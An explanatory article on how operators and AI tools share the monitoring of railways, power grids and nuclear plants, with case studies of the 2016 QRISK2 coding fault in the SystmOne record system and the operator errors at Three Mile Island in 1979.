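# AI monitoring of trains, power grids and nuclear plants: human-machine error and safety assurance

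## How people, displays and AI share the monitoring of large systems

Railway networks, power grids and nuclear plants are too big for the people who run them to watch directly, and parts of them are too dangerous to go near, so operators watch them from control rooms. An operator is anyone who monitors and controls a technical system in real time. A railway signaller sees trains as coloured segments on a track map, a grid controller sees power flows as numbers on a wiring diagram, and a reactor operator sees temperatures, pressures and water levels from instruments behind concrete. The displays, alarms and controls through which operators see the system and act on it form the human-machine interface. For the signaller, these are the track map, the list of alarms and the commands that set a route.

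Operators have run equipment through ordinary computers for decades. AI monitoring is more recent. It uses a trained model, a program that learns patterns from data rather than following rules an engineer wrote, to detect, diagnose, rank or predict abnormal conditions for operators or engineers. For example, a model trained on the vibration of a healthy pump can flag an odd pattern before any reading reaches a fixed alarm limit.

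A risk calculator is much simpler than a control room's monitoring system. It turns a short, fixed list of inputs about one case into one risk estimate. For example, a doctor enters a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits and gets the percentage chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. The calculator's single user usually has time to question the result, whereas several people in a control room monitor hundreds or thousands of linked numbers and sometimes have only minutes to question them.

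### From the sensor to the control action

In a tank that feeds a cooling system, for example, a sensor turns the water level into an electrical signal. A computer converts the signal into metres, compares it with preset limits and may pass it to an automatic controller that opens or closes a valve. A display shows the number, and an alarm sounds if the level drops too low. An operator notices the alarm, works out what it means, perhaps asks a colleague, and starts a second pump.

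Sensors can stop working entirely. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut all power to several units of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the crews could no longer monitor or control key cooling functions. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes how the operators, who had no suitable procedure, powered sensors with car batteries.

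A failed sensor that keeps giving readings is worse in one respect than one that stops, because the computer treats the readings as real. On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a failed radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground, on the captain's side. The first officer had a second one, and the crew knew about the fault. They did not realise that the bad reading was also feeding the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The engines gave less thrust than the approach needed, the aircraft stalled, and the crew could not recover it. Feary and Roth note that the display made things harder, because one label stood for two different autothrottle behaviours and the crew had reason to expect the one that was not active. The automation was conventional and used no trained model.

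Automatic control can also hide a fault even when the display works correctly. The British psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called this camouflage. If a tank springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet valve wider to keep the level constant. The operator sees a steady reading until the valve can open no further, and by then the leak may be beyond control.

Alarms are meant to catch what people overlook, but they can fail in two ways. An alarm can fail to sound, and an operator who relies on it then has little reason to suspect a problem. Alarms can also arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them, which is called an alarm flood. One electrical fault might set off three hundred alarms in a minute, with the one that identifies the fault halfway down the list.

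*The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024), a review from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, uses a common division of operator errors into slips and lapses, where the action departs from what the person meant to do, and mistakes, where the person meant to do the wrong thing. Pressing the button for pump 1 while intending pump 2 is a slip. Choosing pump 2 when the real trouble is a blocked pipe is a mistake, which a better button would not prevent. The review also repeats an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants result directly or indirectly from human error. That figure deserves little weight, because if errors by designers and managers count as indirect causes, it is hard to see which accidents would be excluded.

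A colleague may catch an error, or may add a second opinion that makes matters worse. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging near Überlingen in Germany. An automatic collision-avoidance system gave the pilots one instruction, and an air traffic controller almost at once gave a different one. One crew followed the controller, who was wrong, and the aircraft collided. Still, obeying the automatic system may not always be right. Feary and Roth point out that crews still sometimes disregard it, in some cases appropriately, and that it is unclear how often.

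Last, the control action can fail, as when a valve sticks after the command goes out. The operator will know only if another measurement shows what the valve, or the water, actually did.

### Four jobs for an AI tool

An AI tool can enter this chain at several points, and the effects of its errors depend largely on where it enters. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work that machines can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For AI in a control room, the close equivalents are detecting, diagnosing, advising and acting. In the case of the leaking tank, a detection tool would flag the water level as abnormal, and a diagnostic tool would identify a leak in the feed pipe. An advisory tool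 would recommend starting pump 2 and closing off the pipe, while a tool that acts would do both itself.

If a detection tool misses a leak, operators are roughly where they would have been without it, provided they are still checking for leaks themselves. A false alarm distracts them, and after enough false alarms they learn to ignore the tool. A wrong diagnosis has wider effects because it influences how operators interpret everything that follows. An operator who already believes there is a leak may take a later drop in pressure as confirmation when the cause is a failing pump.

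Wrong advice also rests on a diagnosis, often one the operator never sees. The main worry with such advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, or to miss what it leaves out. A signaller whose tool lists two trains in conflict may deal with those two and miss a third that the tool left out. Operators can also rely on the computer too little. Bainbridge reports a study in which performance got worse with computer help because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

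When the tool acts, nobody can stop its error before it affects the equipment. A person can only correct the error afterwards, and must first notice that the tool has acted. This was the case with the autothrottle at Amsterdam.

Real tools often do more than one of the four jobs. A program that ranks alarms by urgency is also making a kind of diagnosis, and a busy operator will treat the top alarm as advice. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher, Kaber, agree with him on a more basic objection, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions can conflict with what people see in practice. The four jobs are therefore a reasonable guide to where an error goes next, but finding out how often operators catch it requires observations in real or realistic control rooms. Trials of AI advice for grids and railways have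 begun to provide some.

### What changes with size

A single tank is easy to understand on its own, but in a plant its level depends on a pump, the pump on an electrical supply, and the supply on other equipment that may need the same cooling water. On a power grid, the links run over enormous distances, so a sudden disturbance near Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York. An operator who changes one variable changes others, some of them shown on a colleague's screen. Each operator also sees only part of the system. A signaller sees one stretch of line, and a grid controller may see little beyond the border of the company's own network, so an action that makes sense on one operator's screen can do harm in a part of the system that someone else monitors.

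Size also weakens safeguards that seem independent. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several of them at once. An everyday example is two alarm systems that fail together because they share a power supply. In an extreme case, the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out power at several reactor units at once.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory from such features after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, so steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and a change in one part rapidly changes others. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives everyday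 examples. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one is interactively complex, because trouble near the end can cause trouble at the beginning. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

Perrow argues that in systems with both properties, two or more small failures will sooner or later combine in a way no designer foresaw, defeat the safeguards and spread before the operators understand what is happening. He called such accidents "normal", meaning that they are rare but inherent in the system. Extra safeguards may not prevent them, because each adds parts that can interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan,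 where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke loose and stopped the flow of coolant.

According to the theory, a tightly coupled system needs central command, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the people close to the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both central command and local discretion.

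In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied a Californian utility's grid management, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which involved hazardous work performed daily with very few failures. Their article is mostly about the carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, and is not penalized for being wrong. Training is continuous, and the researchers doubted that any single person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved.

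Dulac and colleagues are not persuaded by either camp. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors and kept wide gaps between aircraft, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Such cases therefore support Perrow's analysis more than they refute it. But Dulac and colleagues think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling.

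This seems right about aircraft. The grid is harder to explain away, since generation has to match demand from second to second and electricity can't be made to wait as an aircraft can. Perrow calls accidents "inevitable" but gives no rate for them, so a plant that has run well for thirty years might be a counterexample or might not have had its accident yet. He also concedes in his entry that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents in his sense, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. The two properties are more useful for identifying where a system needs slack and where its operators need help than for predicting accidents.

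### Bainbridge's argument

Automation has made many of these systems safer overall. Bainbridge's 1983 paper is about how automating a job affects the person who did it. She did not deny that automation could do the job better than a person.

In Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates every task he knows how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. These cases are rare and hard, and they require skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of watching a screen, the expert may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong.

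Operators' knowledge also fades, as does their sense of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that sense. Someone who has to step in suddenly does not have that time. Laboratory studies also show that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about 30 minutes when almost nothing happens. An alarm system therefore takes over the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice if it fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

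The most difficult problem Bainbridge raises is how a person can check a computer's decisions when the computer makes them because human judgement is not good enough. She argued that where an operator must check decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. This condition is hard for many trained models to meet, because their outputs come from large numbers of learned numerical weights, with no sequence of steps that a person could retrace.

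She suggested some hands-on control in every shift or, if that was not possible, simulator practice. Neither fully solves the problem. Nobody can simulate a fault that has not been foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. The most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on laboratory and simulator studies and some experience of industrial plants, and the evidence is mixed. In one study she cites, manual control beat automation on a single simple task, but an autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots on autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply in an aircraft emergency, presumably because their hands were free. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title,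 argues that the problems remain unresolved. He cites later accidents and an experiment in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. The experiment is better evidence than the accidents, because investigators seldom write up the cases in which people took over successfully. Feary and Roth count driverless trains among the successes of automation, in settings that designers could describe and control in advance. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to settings that designers cannot describe and control in this way.

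### Estimating human error and arguing for safety

Engineers who have to decide whether such a system is good enough need to estimate how often its people will fail. Human reliability analysis identifies the errors people could make in a task and estimates their probability. For the tank, an analyst would list the steps (notice the alarm, read the level, choose a pump, start it) and ask how each could go wrong. The analyst would then estimate the human error probability, which is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task when it is needed. If three crews in a hundred fail to start the pump in time on a simulator, a first estimate is 0.03. Conditions that raise or lower this probability, such as stress, time or display quality, are called performance shaping factors. For example, a crew with two minutes to act will fail more often than the same crew with twenty.

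Multiplying error probabilities is risky because of dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. Suppose an operator misses a wrong reading one time in a hundred, and a colleague who checks is equally good. If their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in ten thousand. But if both are looking at the same frozen screen, the second check adds almost nothing, and both will miss it about one time in a hundred.

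Human reliability analysis, as Feary and Roth describe it, should cover the chance that people rescue a situation as well as the chance that they make errors. The Fukushima crews' use of car batteries is the sort of action they mean. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a follow-up to Bainbridge, goes further and treats variation in how people work as an asset without which procedures, training and automation would rarely succeed. However, improvisation is much harder to quantify than a missed alarm.

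Estimates like these become part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the safety case for an AI tool that ranks alarms in one grid control room, engineers might claim that no urgent alarm ever drops off the first screen, and support the claim with tests on that room's own alarm records. The stated setting matters a great deal for a trained model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned to fly by trial and error and beat a Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed a little, what the drones had learned did not carry over, and human champions easily outflew them. A control room also changes whenever engineers add a line, replace a sensor or rewrite an alarm limit.

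## A medical risk calculator: the QRISK2 error in British surgeries

British general practitioners (GPs) use QRISK2, a real counterpart to the heart-attack calculator in the earlier example, to estimate a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors and academics developed it from GP records, and the company ClinRisk publishes the formula. The calculator is simple, but the version built into one widely used record system calculated the wrong percentage for some patients from as early as 2009. The supplier found the fault in 2016.

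### From the patient to the treatment threshold

QRISK2 takes fifteen inputs. Eight of them are age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol ratio and a score for how deprived the neighbourhood is. The other seven are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), has diabetes, or has a close relative who developed heart disease young. ClinRisk released the source code, so anyone can check the list in *Q80_model_4_0_commandLine.c* (2013), the short file that reads the inputs.

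The program gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up to a total, *a*. It then calculates

risk in per cent = 100 × (1 − S^exp(*a*))

where S is the chance that a person with reference values for every input gets through ten years without a heart attack or stroke. For men in the 2015 version, S is about 0.979. A higher *a* means a higher risk.

A doctor then compares the percentage with a threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for the health service, recommends offering statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 10 per cent if lifestyle changes fail or are unsuitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20 per cent. NICE tells doctors to treat the score as an estimate and use their own judgement. Even so, a threshold makes the decision close to a yes or no, so an error of two percentage points can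 change the treatment of a patient at 9 per cent, though it hardly matters for one at 3 per cent.

### The fault in SystmOne

SystmOne, a patient record system made by the company TPP, could fill in the QRISK2 form from a patient's record, so users did not have to type the fifteen facts. GPs record diagnoses as short codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different versions of the coding scheme, called Read 2 and CTV3, so the software needed a table matching one set of codes to the other. TPP's explanation, reported in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), was that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that errors in matching the two schemes made the problem worse.

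So the formula was sound, but the facts entered into it were wrong. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told surgeries in a letter that scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the form, or when a surgery used QRISK2 scores to search its records for patients at risk. The letter, which the doctors' magazine Pulse published as *In full*, said scores were correct if a doctor cleared the form and typed everything in, or if someone used the QRISK2 website.

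TPP identified the errors in April 2016. In May the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had the tool switched off, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, and an on-screen message directed GPs to the online version. TPP then worked with the MHRA and the health service's data agency on new code tables, and told Pulse that the repaired tool had passed external validation. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed the repair and said scores might have been too high or too low.

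The number of patients is usually given as 260,000, but this is a rough estimate. NHS England estimated that an average surgery might have to review "up to around 100 patients", and about 2,600 surgeries used SystmOne. Multiplying the two gives 260,000. TPP gave a range of 260,000 to 270,000. An earlier report in Pulse had described lists of around 20 patients for each partner in a practice, but those lists went back only to October 2015.

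All of these figures count patients due for review, and it is harder to establish how many of their records a doctor reviewed. Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reported that, some time after the lists went out, NHS England warned that about half of the affected surgeries had not opened them.

The number of people harmed is even harder to establish. The MHRA called the risk to patients low, and NHS England wrote in its letter that early tests showed a fairly small average gap between old and new scores. Neither document estimates how many heart attacks or strokes the error caused, or how many people took statins unnecessarily. The recalculated scores cannot provide these figures because they use each patient's current data. If a man scored 8 per cent in 2011 and 13 per cent in 2016, the first score might have been wrong, or his risk might have risen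 because he was five years older.

For patients already on statins, a correct calculation could not establish their untreated risk, because the drug lowers cholesterol, which lowers the score. A patient who now scored 9 per cent might have scored above 10 per cent without treatment. NHS England advised doctors to admit that nobody knew the untreated score, and to let the patient choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it.

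### A worked example: one missing diagnosis

The hypothetical patient is a white man of 55 who has never smoked, with a body mass index of 26, a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) of 130, a cholesterol ratio of 4 and a neighbourhood deprivation score of zero. He also has atrial fibrillation. The calculation uses the 2015 formula as reproduced by the programmer kambala-decapitator (2018) in *Batch processing of health data using QRISK®2-2015 algorithm*. Atrial fibrillation is only an illustration and may not have been among the codes that went wrong in SystmOne.

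| | Diagnosis missing | Diagnosis included |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the weights, *a* | 1.145 | 1.826 |
| exp(*a*) | 3.14 | 6.21 |
| Ten-year risk | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Against the 10% threshold | below | above |

One missing "yes" nearly halves his calculated risk, so his doctor has no reason to bring up statins. Both the correct and incorrect results would have fallen below the 20 per cent threshold in force before 2014. The newer formula, QRISK3, gives almost the same results, 6.7 per cent with the error and 12.6 per cent without it, if his blood pressure varies by a typical amount between visits.

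Automation bias may have helped the fault to last, but even a sceptical doctor would have had little reason to suspect a score of 6.5 per cent, because it is close to what the formula gives a healthy man of that age.

### Where else a calculator can go wrong

Wrong codes are one cause of a wrong percentage, but the simplest is a data entry error, such as typing a blood pressure of 103 instead of 130 or leaving a box empty. The program that kambala-decapitator wrote around the formula treats a blank blood pressure as zero, which lowers the calculated risk for the man in the example (without his atrial fibrillation) from 6.5 to 2.6 per cent. A doctor who saw a blood pressure of zero would notice it at once. A blank for atrial fibrillation is more dangerous because the program treats it as a "no", which is the right answer for most patients and so would not stand out.

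Code mapping can fail even between two programs that use the same formula. In ClinRisk's code for QRISK3, a smoking value of 1 means an ex-smoker. In the version for the statistical language R, described in *R package "QRISK3"* (2020), 1 means someone who has never smoked. A researcher who moves data from the first to the second without converting the smoking values misclassifies every ex-smoker as someone who has never smoked, and no error message appears.

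The formula itself can be wrong if a programmer copies a weight incorrectly. ClinRisk warned of this in its 2013 file, more than two years before TPP found its error. The company said it could not stop people from altering the weights, getting the inputs wrong or programming badly, and that users must check that their copy gave the same results as the original. It added that inaccurate versions could lead to "wrong patients being given the wrong treatment".

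Doctors can also use a correct formula on the wrong patients. In a letter in Pulse, NHS England reminded doctors not to use QRISK2 for people who already have heart disease, or for people with type 1 diabetes or moderate to severe kidney disease, whose risk is high anyway. Yet the formula has inputs for type 1 diabetes and kidney disease, so it will return a percentage for these patients too. More broadly, a formula may fit the people it came from better than anyone else. The 2008 paper that introduced QRISK2, *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, acknowledged a possible "home advantage", because the researchers had tested the formula on a population similar to the one they built it from.

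Finally, a doctor can misread a correct result. A help page for another record system, Vision's *QRISK2 CVD Risk Calculator*, gives 20 per cent as the threshold for starting drugs such as statins. A GP who followed it would not start the man with atrial fibrillation on these drugs, because his score is 12.5 per cent. Patients can also misread the score, which is the average risk among people with the same fifteen facts. Two people with the same score may differ in ways that the formula leaves out.

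### What it takes to check one

A calculator like this is unusually easy to check because its specification is fixed. Any set of inputs has exactly one right answer, which the published code can supply. The R package's developers wrote the QRISK3 formula twice, independently, in two programming languages, and compared both versions with ClinRisk's original on sets of simulated patients who differed by one risk factor at a time. In one set of 48, the first patient scores 17.2 per cent, and the second, identical except for atrial fibrillation, scores 36.0 per cent. All three programs gave identical scores.

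This kind of test will usually identify a wrong weight. It is less good at finding errors that appear only when two conditions occur together, so a developer needs more patients with more varied combinations to find those. Computers can run many such comparisons overnight, although that does not settle how much a given number of tests can prove.

The developers also ran their package on 3.6 million real patient records and found that it separated people at high and low risk about as well as earlier studies had. This is evidence that the formula predicts illness, but such a test would be a poor way to find a fault like TPP's, because a few missing codes among millions of patients might barely change the result.

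The SystmOne fault arose before the calculator received its fifteen inputs, so a test that began with those inputs would not have exposed it, even if the results matched the reference code perfectly. The test has to begin with a coded patient record. A tester could create fictional patients in SystmOne, give each one a diagnosis under every code a GP might use for it, let the software fill in the form, and compare the score with one from the website. Any surgery could have done this for a single patient in a few minutes, but nobody had a particular reason to try, and the check would have found the fault only if the surgery happened to pick a faulty code. The supplier should therefore run the full test before release and after every change to the codes or the formula.

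When testing fails, the last safeguard is to find the affected patients. SystmOne had saved the old scores, so TPP could recalculate them and sort patients by urgency. The most urgent were people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20 per cent to 20 or more. The data agency traced patients who had since moved to surgeries with other software. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered surgeries £6.50 for each affected patient, paid for by TPP, and set a deadline of 31 October 2017 for starting treatment changes. If surgeries had claimed for all 260,000 patients, the bill would have been about £1.7 million. The deadline was about eighteen months after TPP found the error and more than eight years after the earliest faulty scores.

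### A small error in many patients

TPP said that most of the variations were small and that only a "handful" of patients in each surgery would need to see a GP because their score had crossed a threshold. Doctors' representatives thought this was optimistic. Grant Ingrams, of the GPs' committee on IT, told Pulse that any patient whose original treatment decision was affected would need a proper consultation. Even by TPP's estimate, if a handful means five, 13,000 people across 2,600 surgeries might have to change treatment.

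A wrong line in a code table affects every patient with that code, in every surgery that uses the software, until somebody repairs it, whereas a GP who mistypes a blood pressure affects one patient and will probably type the next one correctly. The table error is a common-cause failure: two doctors in different towns who each checked the same patient in SystmOne would have got the same wrong score. The MHRA's description of the risk as low is fair for a typical patient on the lists, but how thoroughly the table should have been tested depends on the total harm across all those patients.

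### QRISK and its regulation now

QRISK3 came out in 2018 and needs seven more facts than QRISK2, including migraine, steroid use and severe mental illness. In *Identifying adults who are likely to be at high risk*, NICE expects surgeries to use QRISK3, or QRISK2 if their record system does not yet include the newer version. But Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*, from about September 2025, reported that 92 per cent of scores in 2023/24, some eight million, came from QRISK2. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said suppliers had not upgraded, "apparently because of concerns about funding and liability".

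The 2016 error seems to be part of the reason. In *QRISK3 calculator*, Ardens, which makes add-ons for GP record systems, cites the MHRA alert when explaining the risks of building the new formula into those systems. Another company, Primary Care IT, does offer a limited version under licence for EMIS, SystmOne's main rival.

The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, says in its guidance on *Clinical calculators* that a score a doctor can easily verify, such as a sum of points for symptoms, is unlikely to count as a medical device. QRISK3 is much harder to verify. *Calculate QRISK®3 Scores* (2024), a draft NHS requirement for record systems, says the MHRA has indicated that the QRISK3 algorithms are medical devices which need registration. Under the draft, suppliers could connect to a ready-made calculation service or write their own version from the published algorithm. With either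 option, someone still has to turn the codes in a patient's record into the right inputs. Suppliers would also have to register the resulting software with the MHRA, explain how they had dealt with a list of known risks, and demonstrate the software to NHS England online. A demonstration can cover only a few patients, so it is no substitute for the automatic comparison described above.

The draft, added in January 2024, had no effective date. In the autumn of 2025, GPs without a built-in version who wanted the recommended score were typing 22 items into the QRISK website, which brings back the risk of data-entry errors. The website, which was the safe alternative to SystmOne in 2016, now carries a warning that health professionals should not use it for direct patient care.

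## Three Mile Island: an indicator that showed the command instead of the valve

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted after a valve stuck open and a control-room light led operators to believe it had closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, this was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects. The control room had no AI and very little modern computing.

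### The first eight minutes

The reactor had two loops of water. The first carried heat away from the core at a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling. In the steam generators, this heat boiled the water in the second loop, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, controlled the pressure in the first loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

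At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to stop, and the turbine shut down automatically. The water in the first loop got hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), about 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, which the water had to carry away.

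Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

The indicator light was working correctly, but it showed what the control system had told the valve to do, and the operators needed to know the valve's actual state. The two are the same whenever the valve works, so an operator can rely on such a light for years without learning the difference.

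The crew also had a separate problem. Three emergency pumps had started, and an operator saw them running, but two closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Each valve had a light that correctly showed it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, another operator, Craig Faust, found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew as they tried to understand the main problem.

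### Why a high water level led the crew to cut the cooling

Water and steam were now escaping through the relief valve. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and two large emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the first loop. If the crew had left them on, the accident would have been minor.

However, the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core, and the NRC explains that the staff assumed it did as long as the pressurizer level was high enough. The operators had also learned in training never to let the loop fill completely, because the pressure becomes hard to control without the cushion of steam. Edward Frederick, the other operator at the panel, later testified that the fast-rising level made him think the emergency pumps were adding too much water. About two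 and a half minutes after the pumps started, he turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. About five and a half minutes in, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the loop as a whole was losing water. The operators responded to the rising level by draining more water.

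In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. At full flow, the emergency pumps could easily have replaced the average loss of 320 gallons a minute, but Frederick had set the flow too low.

### The readings that could have corrected them

Several other readings pointed to a leak or to boiling.

| Reading | What it meant | How the crew responded |
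|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling while the temperature stayed constant, in the first minutes | The loop was losing water | Went by the pressurizer level |
| Drain pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F (141°C) | The relief valve was open | Put it down to a small existing leak and leftover heat |
| High water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building, 4:11 | Water was leaking from the system | Later stopped the sump pumps, in case the water was radioactive |
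| Neutron count above normal, 4:20 | There was steam in the core | Did not recognise the cause |
| Main coolant pumps shaking violently, soon after 5:00 | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Turned them off to protect them |

The temperature of the drain pipe was the most direct evidence about the valve. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. But the pipe normally ran hot because some valve was leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just above 200°F. He expected the pipe to be even hotter for a while because the relief valve had just opened. He recalled a reading of around 230°F during the accident, although the recorded data reached 285°F. Another procedure required operators to close the block valve, a backup that could have stopped the leak, once the pipe reached 130°F.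 The pipe was already hotter than that before the accident began, so they should have closed the block valve by then.

The boiling was harder to see because no single instrument showed it. Water boils at about 645°F at the plant's normal pressure, but at only about 580°F when the pressure falls to 1,350 psi. Coolant at 580°F is therefore safely liquid at normal pressure but about to turn to steam at 1,350 psi. The control room displayed pressure and temperature separately, so the operators had to combine them.

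They also had to do this during an alarm flood. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information. The plant computer also printed a list of alarms, but the printer fell more than two hours behind. For example, if a printer prints fifteen lines a minute and thirty alarms arrive each minute, an alarm that comes in after ten minutes has 150 lines ahead of it and will appear ten minutes late. The list helped investigators afterwards, but it was too late to help the crew decide what to do next.

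The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, but it is not clear why. The reactor supplier's representative had asked about the valve in a telephone call shortly after six. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try. If the caller or the new supervisor was responsible, the crew benefited from someone who had not spent two hours with the first explanation. Nearly another hour passed before the crew turned the emergency pumps back up. By that time as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water, and parts of it had probably reached 3,500 to 4,000°F.

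### Was it operator error?

Other investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, and it called their actions the major factor in making it serious. But it thought this did not explain why they acted that way, and it blamed their training, the procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

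It is hard to blame these particular operators, because average American operators would probably have done no better. The plant's training programme met the NRC's standard, and its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The President's Commission still found the training inadequate for the accident, because the standard allowed it to be shallow. The crew said they had never met this combination of events, in the plant or on a simulator.

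An earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, is even stronger evidence. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake, but the conditions did not lead to a serious accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same mistake could be very serious under other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. No new instructions followed. When two crews in different states make the same mistake, the most likely explanation is something they share, such as their training or their instruments.

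The President's Commission went further and said that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". This is close to Perrow's view of such systems, but the Commission was describing correctable faults, and it thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have helped the crew significantly. Inevitability cannot be tested, but the evidence does show that the mistake was likely. "Operator error" accurately describes what Frederick did with the pumps, but the label does little to help prevent another accident.

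### New procedures and control rooms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. The operator had to work out what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a turbine shutdown, and then find the matching instructions, so a crew with the wrong diagnosis would follow the wrong procedure. After the accident, American plants moved to symptom-based procedures, which start from a few vital functions. The operator checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core has enough cooling water and whether heat can get out, and restores whichever function is failing, even if the cause is still unknown. For example, the operator may cut back emergency cooling only if the water is well below its boiling point. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water at Three Mile Island would have failed that check, however high the pressurizer level was.

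A procedure like this depends on the right readings. The NRC required plants to install instruments that directly showed whether relief valves were open, and others that showed how close the coolant was to boiling. Under *Task I.D* of the NRC's post-accident programme, plants also had to review their control room design and add a console that brought the main safety readings together. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980), written for the NRC, described how to carry out such a review.

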